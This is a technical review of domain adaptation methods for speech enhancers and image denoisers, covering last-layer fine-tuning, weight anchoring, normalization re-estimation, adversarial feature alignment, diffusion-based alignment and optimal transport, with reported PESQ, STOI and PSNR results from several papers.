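Tseng and colleagues trained a speech enhancer on 8,000 utterances mixed with white noise, a train, the sea, an aircraft cabin and an aeroplane taking off, at −5, 0, 5 and 10 dB. The target noises were a crying baby, a bell and a siren at −1 and 1 dB. Both target levels lie within the training range, so the mismatch is mainly in the type of noise. The enhancer was a BLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the recording forwards and backwards, and they retrained only its output layer.

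The adaptation data ranged from 20 to 400 patches of about two seconds each, or 40 seconds to 14 minutes of speech. The closed-form update outperformed gradient descent at every size, and by the most when there were few patches. Even 20 patches contain 2,560 time frames, several times the number of inputs to the output layer, which was enough to refit the layer without relying on its old weights.

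The table gives exact PESQ scores for two further tests. One used the BLSTM with speakers who were not in its training data. The other used FullSubNet, a stronger enhancer with publicly available weights, and again retrained only the last layer.

| Network and noise | Unprocessed | Before adaptation | Gradient descent | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM, baby at −1 dB | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
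| BLSTM, bell at −1 dB | 1.96 | 1.97 | 2.18 | 2.44 |
| BLSTM, siren at −1 dB | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.81 | 2.03 |
| BLSTM, average of all six conditions | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| FullSubNet, baby at −1 dB | 1.08 | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.61 |
| FullSubNet, bell at −1 dB | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| FullSubNet, siren at −1 dB | 1.17 | 2.58 | 2.92 | 3.02 |
| FullSubNet, average of all six conditions | 1.11 | 2.28 | 2.82 | 2.94 |

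Retraining one layer clearly improved quality for both networks. Before adaptation, the BLSTM barely improved speech mixed with bell noise. The two networks' PESQ scores can't be compared, because the unprocessed recordings score 1.69 in one test and 1.11 in the other, even though their STOI is 0.81 in both. The tests probably used different versions of PESQ.

Intelligibility changed much less. The BLSTM's average STOI rose from 0.82 to 0.84 with gradient descent and 0.85 with the closed form. FullSubNet's STOI was between 0.91 and 0.95 before adaptation. The closed form left it unchanged in every condition, and gradient descent lowered it by 0.01 or 0.02.

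The closed form's advantage over gradient descent suggests that gradient descent stopped well short of the minimum, so a better learning rate or more steps might remove much of the advantage. The closed form's speed is a more dependable benefit. With 40 utterances, it took about 7 minutes, while gradient descent took 25 minutes. The speech tests don't include a network with all layers retrained, or scores on the five original noises after adaptation. Forgetting could be considerable because the output layer no longer depends on source data.

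The deblurring experiment used SRCNN, a small convolutional network for sharpening images. Tseng and colleagues trained it on images with ×3 blur, roughly the blur that remains after shrinking an image to a third of its size and enlarging it again. They then adapted its last layer to ×4 and ×6 blur. On their example pictures, the closed-form solution reached a higher PSNR with 256 small patches than gradient descent with 16,384.

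This is less surprising given that the closed form already had ample data. A convolution computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the values under its kernel, so every pixel supplies one equation for the same least-squares formula. The last layer of the three-layer SRCNN has a 5 × 5 kernel over 32 channels, or 800 weights, and 256 patches of 33 × 33 pixels supply more than 200,000 equations.

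Gradient descent gave results that went up and down as the number of patches grew. Tseng and colleagues suspect local minima, but a linear last layer has none under squared error. Slow or unstable training is a more likely cause, especially since they fine-tuned with a batch size of 1.

### Anchoring and averaging the weights

When more than the last layer is trainable, a penalty can keep the weights near their original values θ₀:

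penalty = λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In the single-gain example, fine-tuning at the new noise level with λ = 2 gives a gain of 0.65 instead of 0.5. The error at the new level is 0.545, close to the best possible 0.50, and the error at the old level is 0.228 instead of 0.3125. Replay, which mixes source examples into the new training data, has a similar effect because the network then trains on a range of noise levels.

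Sharma and Firos (2026), in *Few-Shot Transfer for Speech Enhancement Using SEGAN with Stability Guardrails*, combine anchoring and replay with two other safeguards. One is weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network:

θ̄ₜ = α θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

The other is a consistency loss, which penalises the network when its output on source recordings differs from that of a frozen copy of the original network. SEGAN normally trains against a second network that learns to distinguish enhanced speech from clean speech, but this version leaves out the second network and has 2.95 million weights.

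The source domain was VoiceBank-DEMAND, with 11,572 training pairs. The target was MiniLibriMix, in which a second speaker and background noise cover the wanted voice. Sharma and Firos adapted the network with 300 three-second pairs, or 15 minutes of audio. In the first stage, they made two passes over these pairs with all four safeguards and two source recordings for every target recording. In the second stage, they made ten passes at ten times the learning rate, dropped the safeguards and added a loss on the spectrogram.

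| Version | Source PESQ | Source STOI | Target PESQ | Target STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 1.842 | 90.8% | 1.110 | 71.4% |
| First stage, all safeguards | 1.849 | 90.8% | 1.113 | 71.5% |
| First stage without weight averaging | 1.887 | 90.9% | 1.141 | 73.0% |
| First stage without anchoring | 1.849 | 90.8% | 1.113 | 71.5% |
| First stage without the consistency loss | 1.851 | 90.8% | 1.114 | 71.5% |
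| First stage with equal shares of source and target | 1.854 | 90.8% | 1.116 | 71.7% |
| After the second stage | 1.873 | 90.1% | 1.257 | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the second stage. Although that stage had no protection against forgetting, it lowered STOI on the source domain by only 0.7 points and slightly raised PESQ there. Sharma and Firos's scores are identical to three decimals with and without the anchor, although they describe it as critical and report mild overfitting without it.

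The training settings probably explain both results. Two passes in batches of 8 take roughly 75 to 225 steps, depending on whether the replayed recordings count towards a pass. With α = 0.995, between 32% and 69% of the averaged weights would still come from the original network. With 0.999, which the paper also gives, the share would be at least 80%. So averaging protected the source performance mainly by undoing the adaptation. The anchor had almost no movement to restrain, because at a learning rate of 0.00001 a weight can move by only about 0.002 in 225 steps.

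Sharma and Firos argue that averaging makes training more stable and the second stage more reliable. Scores vary a little more between runs without averaging, but the paper gives no second-stage scores for that version, and none for a second stage that starts directly from the original network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 15 minutes of pairs can help, but weak evidence that the safeguards do. The paper is also inconsistent about whether all layers or only the last block were trainable.

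### A few photographs from a new camera

Every camera sensor has its own noise, so a denoiser trained for one camera often does badly on another. Traditionally, researchers calibrate a noise model for each camera and use it to generate training pairs, but this is slow. In *Lighting Every Darkness in Two Pairs*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2023) instead train a network on many simulated cameras, then fine-tune it for 1,500 steps on two real pairs of clean and noisy images for each amount of brightening. This takes 0.26% of the training time of a leading calibration method. They report that six pairs in total were enough to outperform other calibration-based methods.

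Their network has a separate adjustment of the features for each kind of simulated camera. *Technique Report of CVPR 2024 PBDL Challenges* describes how one team fine-tuned it. The team started from the average of these adjustments, which isn't specialised to any one camera, and used an extra 3 × 3 convolution to learn the real noise that the simulation leaves out.

Retraining the whole network can also work. *MIPI 2024 Challenge on Few-shot RAW Image Denoising* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition to denoise raw sensor images from two unnamed cameras, one with two training scenes and the other with five. The winning team trained an ordinary network for about 300,000 steps on simulated noise of widely varying strength and character, then fine-tuned it for about 5,000 steps without changing its structure. The team scored 31.23 dB by averaging the outputs of four such models.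 The runner-up, which scored 30.97 dB, pretrained on more than 1,500 real pairs from other cameras and fine-tuned at a fiftieth of the initial learning rate.

The team that finished last, with 23.43 dB, trained on a mixture of the challenge images and public data sets. The teams differed in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the top results show that full fine-tuning after broad pretraining can work with only a few scenes. The organisers photographed each scene 50 times at various settings, and every image has millions of pixels, so even a few scenes provide many examples of the noise, though little variety of subjects.

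Real pairs from other cameras can fill this gap, but some of them do harm. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Domain Learning for Cross-domain Image Denoising*, filter them automatically:

1. Train the network on about 20 pairs from the new camera.
2. Set aside a random part of these pairs for validation.
3. Take a training step on the remaining pairs and a batch from another camera.
4. Keep the step if the validation PSNR exceeds the average of the best earlier scores, and otherwise undo it.
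5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then fine-tune on the new camera's pairs alone.

This method averaged 47.7 dB when each of five phones in turn was the new camera, compared with 45.6 dB for training on the other phones and then fine-tuning. For four larger cameras in very low light, the figures were 37.0 and 35.8 dB. Part of the gain could come from the network, which also receives the sensor type and its sensitivity setting. But on the Sony camera, the same network scored 37.28 dB with the filtering and 35.88 dB without it, and the lower score is about the same as that of ordinary fine-tuning.

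Qian and colleagues also added bad data on purpose. Fine-tuning on the Sony pairs alone scored 35.01 dB. Adding bright pictures with artificial Gaussian noise lowered the score to 34.59 dB, and adding pairs whose noisy and clean images didn't match lowered it to 19.06 dB. With filtering, the scores were 35.13 and 34.99 dB respectively. Fine-tuning on a few pairs doesn't always beat a method that uses unlabelled images well. In their phone results, Blind2Unblind, which learns from noisy images without clean references, outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, reaching 47.1 dB.

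Flaws in real pairs may be part of the reason. According to *YOND* (2025), the supposedly clean images in public data sets often contain leftover noise or are slightly misaligned with the noisy ones, and networks trained on them overfit to particular cameras. Its method estimates the noise from a single image instead. In *GuidNoise* (2025), a generative model uses one noisy and clean pair as a guide to produce more noisy images of the same kind for training.

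Restricting what the network can output helps when only two labelled examples are available. *Oracle Supervision Transfers for Hyperparameter Prediction in Model-Based Image Denoising* (2026) describes a network that only chooses the settings of a classical smoothing method. After pretraining on other kinds of noise and adaptation to two examples of smartphone noise, it scored 33.73 dB, with a spread of 0.49 dB between runs. Without the pretraining on noise, it scored 31.80 dB, with a spread of 3.40 dB. One fixed setting derived from the same two examples scored 31.89 dB, with a spread of 2.46 dB. Pretraining thus made the result depend much less on which two examples were used.

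### Pictures that get worse

All these scores are averages, and adaptation can improve the average while damaging many individual images. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2026), in *Shrink by the Tail, Cap by the Mean*, measured how often this happens. They used low-rank adapters to adapt five denoisers to 20 cameras, with four pairs per camera, and scored 256 × 256 crops from other scenes. The average gain was 1.98 dB, but 19.5% of the crops got worse, and 7.2% got worse by more than 1 dB. On two cameras in the PolyU collection, the average rose by 0.12 dB, but 45.1% of the crops got worse.

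Validation on the same few photographs did not reveal the problem. Wattad and colleagues trained on the left half of each photograph and used the right half to decide when to stop. In the right halves of the PolyU photographs, only 20.3% of the crops got worse, less than half the share in new scenes.

Their remedy is to apply only part of the adaptation. Let d be the adapted output minus the original output, and r the clean image minus the original output. Adding a fraction c of the correction d reduces the squared error by

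‖r‖² − ‖r − c·d‖² = ‖d‖² · c(2t − c), with t = ⟨r, d⟩ / ‖d‖²

The number t measures how well the correction agrees with the error. The best fraction of the correction to apply is c = t, and the crop gets worse if c is more than 2t. For t = 0.3, applying the full correction increases the squared error by 0.4‖d‖², while applying 30% of it reduces the squared error by 0.09‖d‖².

Calculating t requires the clean image, so Wattad and colleagues predict t instead. They trained two small models on four other cameras, one to predict the average of t and one to predict a low value that t should fall below only 5% of the time. The fraction c is the smaller of the predicted average and twice the predicted low value, kept between 0 and 1. A crop can then get worse only if its true t is below the predicted low value.

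| Correction applied | Average gain | Crops that got worse | Worse by more than 1 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.98 dB | 19.5% | 7.17% |
| Half of it everywhere | 1.34 dB | 11.9% | 1.86% |
| A predicted fraction for each crop | 1.92 dB | 7.6% | 0.53% |

The predicted fraction keeps nearly all of the average gain and removes most of the severe damage. Results were similar when Wattad and colleagues retrained a fixed subset of the weights instead of using low-rank adapters. The method takes 10.8 to 21.5 times as long to run as the adapted network alone, but a version with simpler predictions takes 2.4 to 2.9 times as long and loses about 0.04 dB.

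Mismatch also affects the predictions. On PolyU, t fell below the low prediction for 30.8% of the crops instead of the intended 5%. Even so, the share of PolyU crops that got worse dropped from 45.1% to 16.9%, and the average gain rose from 0.12 to 0.27 dB.

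## Aligning the network's internal features

Feature alignment needs only noisy recordings or images from the target domain and the original training pairs, whereas fine-tuning needs clean references from the target domain. It treats the network as an encoder, the early layers that compute features, and a decoder, the later layers that turn those features into a clean estimate. If the encoder produces the same distribution of features from speech in siren noise as from speech in the training noise, the decoder should also work on the siren recordings, even though it was trained only on the original pairs.

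### A bound on the target error

The usual justification is a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that sort inputs into two groups. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and target domains. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the classifiers under consideration behave on the two domains. Any two of them disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier can reach. With finite samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

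To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. By the definition of d, this rate exceeds the disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½ d. On source inputs, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

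For noise mismatch, the source error is the network's error on its training noise. The divergence is large if the features can be used to tell which noise was present. The joint error is large if no single network can do well on both noises. For the single-gain denoiser, the lowest joint error at noise variances of 0.25 and 1 is 0.77. Of this, 0.70 would remain even if each noise level had its own best gain, and the other 0.07 arises because both levels share one gain.

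Alignment aims to reduce the divergence, while training on source pairs keeps the source error low. Measuring the joint error requires clean target references, so without them alignment relies on the assumption that this error is small. The bound takes a different form for other losses, including those used in denoising. It can also be uninformative when the domains are completely distinguishable, because ½ d can then equal 1 and no error rate exceeds 1.

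A domain classifier gives a practical estimate of a closely related divergence. Label source features 0 and target features 1, train a classifier to separate them, and measure its error rate e on new examples. The estimate is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

An error rate of 50%, no better than guessing, gives a divergence of 0, and an error rate of 10% gives 1.6.

### Re-estimating normalization statistics

The simplest form of alignment recomputes the mean μ and standard deviation σ used in batch normalization from target inputs, without changing any learned weights. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract μ from each feature and divide by σ. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. In use, the network applies stored averages from the source domain. If noise changes the features, these averages no longer fit, and the later layers receive values that are off-centre or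 too widely spread.

With few target inputs, the new statistics are unreliable. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mixed them with the old ones:

μ̄ = (N·μ_S + n·μ_T) / (N + n)

They mixed the variances in the same way. Here n is the number of target images, and N is the number of images the source statistics count as. With N = 16 and a single target image, the target mean gets a weight of 1/17.

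Schneider and colleagues tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images that Wang and colleagues also used. They measured mean corruption error, which expresses a network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard classifier.

| Target images per adaptation | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
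| None | 76.7% |
| 1 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 65.0% |
| 50,000 | 62.2% |

Adapting on 16 to 32 images gave nearly the full gain. Without the source statistics (N = 0), the adapted network needed about eight images to match the unadapted one. All 25 classifiers in a standard software library improved, typically by about 10 points.

The method corrects only changes that the target images have in common. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, the share of misclassified images fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also did not help networks with very broad training. For a large classifier pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation raised the mean corruption error from 45.7% to 47.3%.

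More recent tests confirm the benefit for networks with batch normalization. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) used a benchmark of small corrupted images to compare re-estimating the statistics with two methods that also train the normalization layers. All three were more accurate than the unadapted classifier at every severity of corruption. Tent, one of the three, raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the worst.

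Many current networks, including most transformers, use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each input, so they have no stored averages to replace. *Tempora* (2026), a comparison of adaptation methods, therefore omits re-estimation from its tests on a vision transformer. In *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026), the standard versions of Tent and a similar method changed nothing in four networks with layer normalization, because they search only for batch normalization layers. Results for such networks can make a method look ineffective when it was never applied.

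### Matching covariances and kernel means

Normalization treats each feature separately, so it does not correct differences in how features vary together. For example, two features may each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both domains, but be positively correlated in the source domain and negatively correlated in the target domain.

CORAL (correlation alignment), which Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) introduced in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, also matches the covariances, which describe how features vary together. With C_S and C_T as the covariance matrices of the source and target features, it looks for the linear transformation A of the source features that minimizes

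‖AᵀC_S A − C_T‖²

The norm adds up the squares of all entries in the matrix. In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute C_S and C_T, and add 1 to each diagonal entry for stability.
2. Multiply the source features by C_S^(−1/2), which removes their correlations.
3. Multiply the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives them the correlations of the target features.
4. Train the classifier on the transformed source features and their original labels.

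If a single feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the source domain and 6 in the target domain, this multiplies the source values by 3, apart from the small effect of the added 1. With 4,096 features and a few thousand examples, the calculation took less than a minute on a laptop.

A later version, Deep CORAL, changes the encoder instead of transforming finished features. It adds a penalty to the training loss, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives as

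L = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where d is now the number of features. Both versions ignore any difference that doesn't show up in the covariances. A steady hiss and a series of rare, loud clicks can have the same average power and spectrum, so the covariances of their raw samples are equal, although a denoiser should treat them very differently.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It compares the average similarity of examples within each domain with the average similarity across domains:

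MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(z, u)]

Here z and z′ are independent source features, u and u′ are independent target features, and the kernel k measures the similarity of two examples. If k is the dot product, MMD is the distance between the two means. Sun and colleagues point out that a quadratic kernel, (1 + zᵀu)², makes the objective similar to CORAL's. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly with distance, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A sample may still be too small to reveal a difference, especially with many features.

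### Training against a domain classifier

Domain-adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a network that learns to find whatever differences remain. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts: the encoder, a predictor for the actual task, and a domain classifier that guesses from the features whether an input came from the source or the target domain. Each training step runs as follows:

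1. The encoder computes features for a batch of source and target inputs.
2. The predictor processes the source features, and its output is compared with the labels to give the task loss L_task.
3. The domain classifier processes all the features, and its mistakes give the domain loss L_dom.
4. The predictor changes its weights to lower L_task, and the domain classifier changes its weights to lower L_dom.
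5. The encoder changes its weights to lower L_task and raise L_dom.

With learning rate η and a weight ρ for the domain loss, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − η( ∂L_task/∂θ − ρ·∂L_dom/∂θ )

The minus sign in front of ρ is the only difference from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. This layer passes features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradients on their way back, so standard software can train the network.

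If the domain classifier's accuracy is no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero, so the method directly targets the middle term of the bound. Ganin and colleagues illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target points were the same crescents rotated by 35°, without labels. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarially trained one classified them all correctly. Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that the features are aligned, though, because the domain classifier may be too weak or poorly trained to find the difference.

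### Crying babies and cafeterias

*Noise Adaptive Speech Enhancement using Domain Adversarial Training* (Liao, Tsao and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to apply this method to unfamiliar noise in speech enhancement. The source domain was 500 sentences mixed with five stationary noises (car, engine, soft wind, strong wind and pink noise) at six SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. The target domain was speech mixed with a baby's crying at 0 dB, without clean references. The domain classifier predicted which of the six noises was present, so adaptation required a noise label for every recording.

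They compared the adapted enhancer with one trained only on the stationary noises and with a reference network that also had clean versions of 220 target recordings. The table gives averages over test SNRs from −3 to 12 dB. None of the networks had trained on the cafeteria noise.

| Training | Crying baby: PESQ | STOI | Cafeteria: PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary noises only | 2.329 | 85.9% | 2.176 | 76.7% |
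| Adversarial, with 60 noisy target recordings | 2.508 | 87.9% | 2.261 | 79.0% |
| With 220 clean and noisy target pairs | 3.272 | 93.3% | 2.201 | 78.2% |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of 19.0% in PESQ and 27.0% in STOI for the crying-baby noise. These are the percentages by which adaptation narrowed the gap to the reference network. The scores themselves rose by 7.7% and 2.3%. PESQ rose further with 140 and 220 noisy recordings, but most of the loss from mismatch remained.

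In cafeteria noise, the adapted network did slightly better than the reference network. Liao, Tsao and colleagues suggest that hiding the noise type makes the features more general. If so, some of the gain in the main result may also come from more general features and not from alignment with the target noise. Making the five source noises indistinguishable from one another might have helped even without recordings of crying babies, but the experiment did not include a network trained that way.

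In *Unsupervised Noise adaptation using Data Simulation*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) later compared adversarial training with another way of using the same unlabelled recordings. Their method, UNA-GAN, simulates the target noise instead of aligning the enhancer's features. A generator turns clean speech into noisy speech, while a second network is trained to distinguish the result from real target recordings. An additional loss helps preserve the words by keeping each part of the simulated spectrogram related to the clean part it came from. The generator then produces as many pairs of clean and noisy speech as needed for ordinary fine-tuning.

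| PESQ | VoiceBank-DEMAND | Crying baby | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| No adaptation | 2.67 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 2.72 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Simulated target noise | 2.91 | 1.78 | 1.59 |
| Fine-tuning on target pairs | 2.95 | – | – |

Adversarial training helped in all three tests, and it helped a lot with crying-baby noise, where the unadapted enhancer was almost useless. Simulation did better in every test. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the adversarial method closed 18% of the gap to fine-tuning on target pairs, and simulation closed 86%. The two adversarial systems differ in design, and the fine-tuned network had seen the clean test recordings, so the true gap is probably smaller. UNA-GAN needed no noise labels and improved the enhancer with only 1.7 minutes of target recordings.

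Adversarial alignment has since become less favoured in speech enhancement. In *Unsupervised Noise Adaptive Speech Enhancement by Discriminator-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2021), Lin, Tseng and colleagues used optimal transport to obtain better scores than adversarial training, also without noise labels. *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior* (2026) lists adversarial learning among the early approaches and describes a move towards methods that use only unlabelled target data. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation* (2025) notes that alignment also needs the source recordings during adaptation, which is a burden for the small devices on which enhancers often run.

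### Alignment through a diffusion model

In *Denoising as Adaptation*, Liao, Yue and colleagues (2024) proposed aligning the restored images instead of the internal features. They argue that aligning high-level features can discard the fine detail that image restoration needs.

Their method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the random noise added to a clean image. This one receives two further images as hints. One is the restoration network's output for a synthetic noisy image, whose clean original is the image that the diffusion model has to denoise. The other is the output for a real noisy photograph of something else. In a preliminary experiment, Liao, Yue and colleagues gave a diffusion model a second noisy copy of the target image and found that it predicted the noise better when this copy was cleaner. The prediction error can therefore serve as a loss for the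 restoration network:

L = E‖ε − ε̂(ỹ, t | r_syn, r_real)‖

ε is the added noise, ỹ is the clean image with that noise, t sets the noise strength, and r_syn and r_real are the two restored images. The two networks train together. The restoration network has to supply better hints to lower the loss, and it also keeps learning from the synthetic pairs. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so restoration takes no longer than before.

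The first version had a shortcut. Only the synthetic hint shows the same scene as ỹ, so the diffusion model learned to recognise it and ignore the real photograph. The restoration network then stopped improving real photographs and began to blur away their detail. To block this shortcut, Liao, Yue and colleagues shuffled the order of the hints at random, so that the diffusion model couldn't identify the synthetic one by its position. They also swapped the restoration network's corrections between the two images to produce two wrongly restored images. An added loss requires the prediction to be worse with these than with the proper ones, so the quality of both restorations affects the prediction.

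Training used synthetic Gaussian noise with σ from 0 to 75 and noisy smartphone photographs without clean versions. On smartphone test photographs, the network without adaptation scored 26.58 dB.

| Version | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Diffusion loss with weak added noise only | 16.77 dB |
| Diffusion loss with strong added noise only | 27.36 dB |
| Diffusion loss with all noise strengths | 32.07 dB |
| With shuffled hints | 32.91 dB |
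| With shuffled hints and swapped corrections | 34.71 dB |

With weak added noise, the diffusion model can easily match the synthetic hint to ỹ, so the shortcut appears early and the result is 10 dB worse than with no adaptation. Even with the full range of noise strengths, blocking the shortcut adds another 2.6 dB. Leaving out the real photographs lowered the score to 26.83 dB, which confirms that the gain comes from the target data.

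They also retrained older alignment methods with the same restoration network and data. One of these, domain separation networks, divides the features into a part shared by both domains and a part specific to each.

| PSNR | Denoising | Rain removal | Deblurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.58 dB | 33.04 dB | 26.27 dB |
| Domain-adversarial training | 30.09 dB | 32.21 dB | 26.11 dB |
| Domain separation networks | 28.40 dB | 33.56 dB | 26.28 dB |
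| Diffusion loss | 34.71 dB | 34.39 dB | 26.46 dB |

The diffusion loss was best on all three tasks, but its advantage fell from 8 dB for denoising to 0.2 dB for deblurring. Liao, Yue and colleagues explain that diffusion models are more sensitive to fine-grained noise than to smooth distortions such as blur. For denoising, methods that learn from noisy photographs without clean references did about as well. Two scored 34.90 and 35.35 dB, compared with 35.52 dB for a deeper network with the diffusion loss.

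### When noise information is needed

Domain-adversarial training lowered the PSNR for rain removal and deblurring, and such failures can be expected because alignment can remove information that restoration needs. A classifier can discard all information about the noise, since it should give the same answer whether a photograph of a dog is noisy or not. A denoiser needs that information because the right amount of smoothing depends on the noise level. If alignment removes it from the features, the decoder has to apply the same compromise amount of smoothing at every noise level.

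Alignment can help or harm depending on what the network computes, as the single-gain denoiser shows. The version trained at a noise variance of 0.25 has a gain of 0.8. When it is tested at a noise variance of 1, the input variance rises from 1.25 to 2. Re-estimated normalization statistics scale the input back, which multiplies the gain by √(1.25/2) = 0.79. The gain becomes 0.63, and the error falls from 0.68 to 0.535, close to the minimum of 0.50.

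Many denoisers instead estimate the noise and subtract it from the input. The same denoiser then estimates the noise as 0.2y and outputs y − 0.2y = 0.8y, so the two versions behave identically before adaptation. Normalization shrinks the noise estimate to 0.16y, although the noise has become stronger. This raises the gain to 0.84 and the error from 0.68 to 0.73. Good results with classifiers on ImageNet-C therefore don't necessarily carry over to denoisers.

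Aligning the outputs doesn't fully avoid the problem. In this example, the best possible estimates have a variance of 0.8 at the lower noise level and 0.5 at the higher one, because the best denoiser shrinks its estimates further toward the mean when the noise is stronger. A domain classifier could tell the two sets of estimates apart, and forcing them to match would make at least one set less accurate. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) analyzes this kind of conflict for regression, which includes denoising, and derives the exact limit on accuracy for each degree of invariance.

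Several speech enhancers take the opposite approach to alignment and give the network information about the noise. *Scaling Speech Enhancement in Unseen Environments with Noise Embeddings* (2018) found that a learned summary of the noise improved enhancement in new environments beyond what more training environments achieved. *Dynamic Noise Embedding* (2020) extracts such a summary from the pauses between words, which contain only noise. *Noise-aware Speech Enhancement using Diffusion Probabilistic Model* (2023) trains a noise classifier together with the enhancer, so that its features identify the noise type as clearly as possible. This helped most on noises absent from the training data, where Liao, Tsao and colleagues instead benefited from hiding the noise type.

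The two findings are compatible if they involve different information. Liao, Tsao and colleagues trained the encoder to remove information about noise type, but they mixed all five source noises at the same six SNRs. Noise level was therefore little help in identifying noise type, and the encoder was under little pressure to remove information about the level. A domain classifier trained on two noise levels would directly push the encoder to remove that information, which a denoiser needs.

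### Matching distributions with the wrong content

Even perfectly aligned features can lead to wrong outputs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for source inputs above −0.5 and target inputs below 1.5, and 0 for all others. Labeling every input between −0.5 and 1.5 as 1, and all others 0, classifies everything correctly.

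If the encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But a feature of 0.7 has the label 1 if it came from the source and 0 if it came from the target. For any given feature value, a classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, because alignment has raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1.

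An encoder might map siren-filled pauses in the target domain to the features of source speech, and target speech to the features of source pauses. If both domains contain equal amounts of speech and pauses, the feature distributions match, but the decoder keeps the siren and mutes the voice.

When the source and target recordings contain different proportions of speech, matching their features exactly makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose speech fills 70% of the source recordings but only 30% of the target recordings. A decoder that is perfect on the source then labels 70% of the target as speech, so it mistakes pauses for speech in at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for classification. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states that when the labels are distributed differently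 in the two domains, better alignment means a worse joint error.

One solution is to align the features separately for each class, matching speech with speech and pauses with pauses. This requires estimated labels for the target data, which may be wrong, and an enhancer's output has no natural classes. Simulating the target noise also avoids the problem, because each simulated recording is made from a known clean one. *Effective Noise-aware Data Simulation for Domain-adaptive Speech Enhancement Leveraging Dynamic Stochastic Perturbation* (2024) extends this approach with an encoder that extracts noise characteristics from target recordings and passes them to the generator. Lin and colleagues still use alignment, but they compare inputs and outputs together, so that a target recording should match a source recording only if both the noisy speech and the clean estimate are similar.

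## Matching the two domains with optimal transport

Feature alignment makes two sets of examples similar as a whole. Optimal transport also matches individual source examples to target examples, by finding how to move one set onto the other with the least total movement. If a noisy target recording has no clean reference, the reference of its matched source recording can then serve instead.

### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

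The calculation starts from a cost matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving source example i to target example j. A common choice is the squared distance between the two. A transport plan γ is a matrix of the same size, in which γᵢⱼ is the share of the total that goes from i to j. No share can be negative. Each row must add up to the weight of its source example, and each column to the weight of its target example. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest total cost:

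⟨γ, C⟩ = Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Take two source values, 1 and 4, and two target values, 2 and 6, each with a weight of one half. The squared distances are:

| | Target 2 | Target 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Source 4 | 4 | 4 |

Pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 6 gives an average squared distance of (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The swapped pairing gives (25 + 4) / 2 = 14.5. Plans that split a value between both targets give averages in between, so 2.5 is the minimum.

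The Wasserstein distance W_p uses the distance raised to the power p as its cost and takes the p-th root of the minimum cost. In this example, W₂ is √2.5 ≈ 1.58, and W₁, which uses the plain distances, is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

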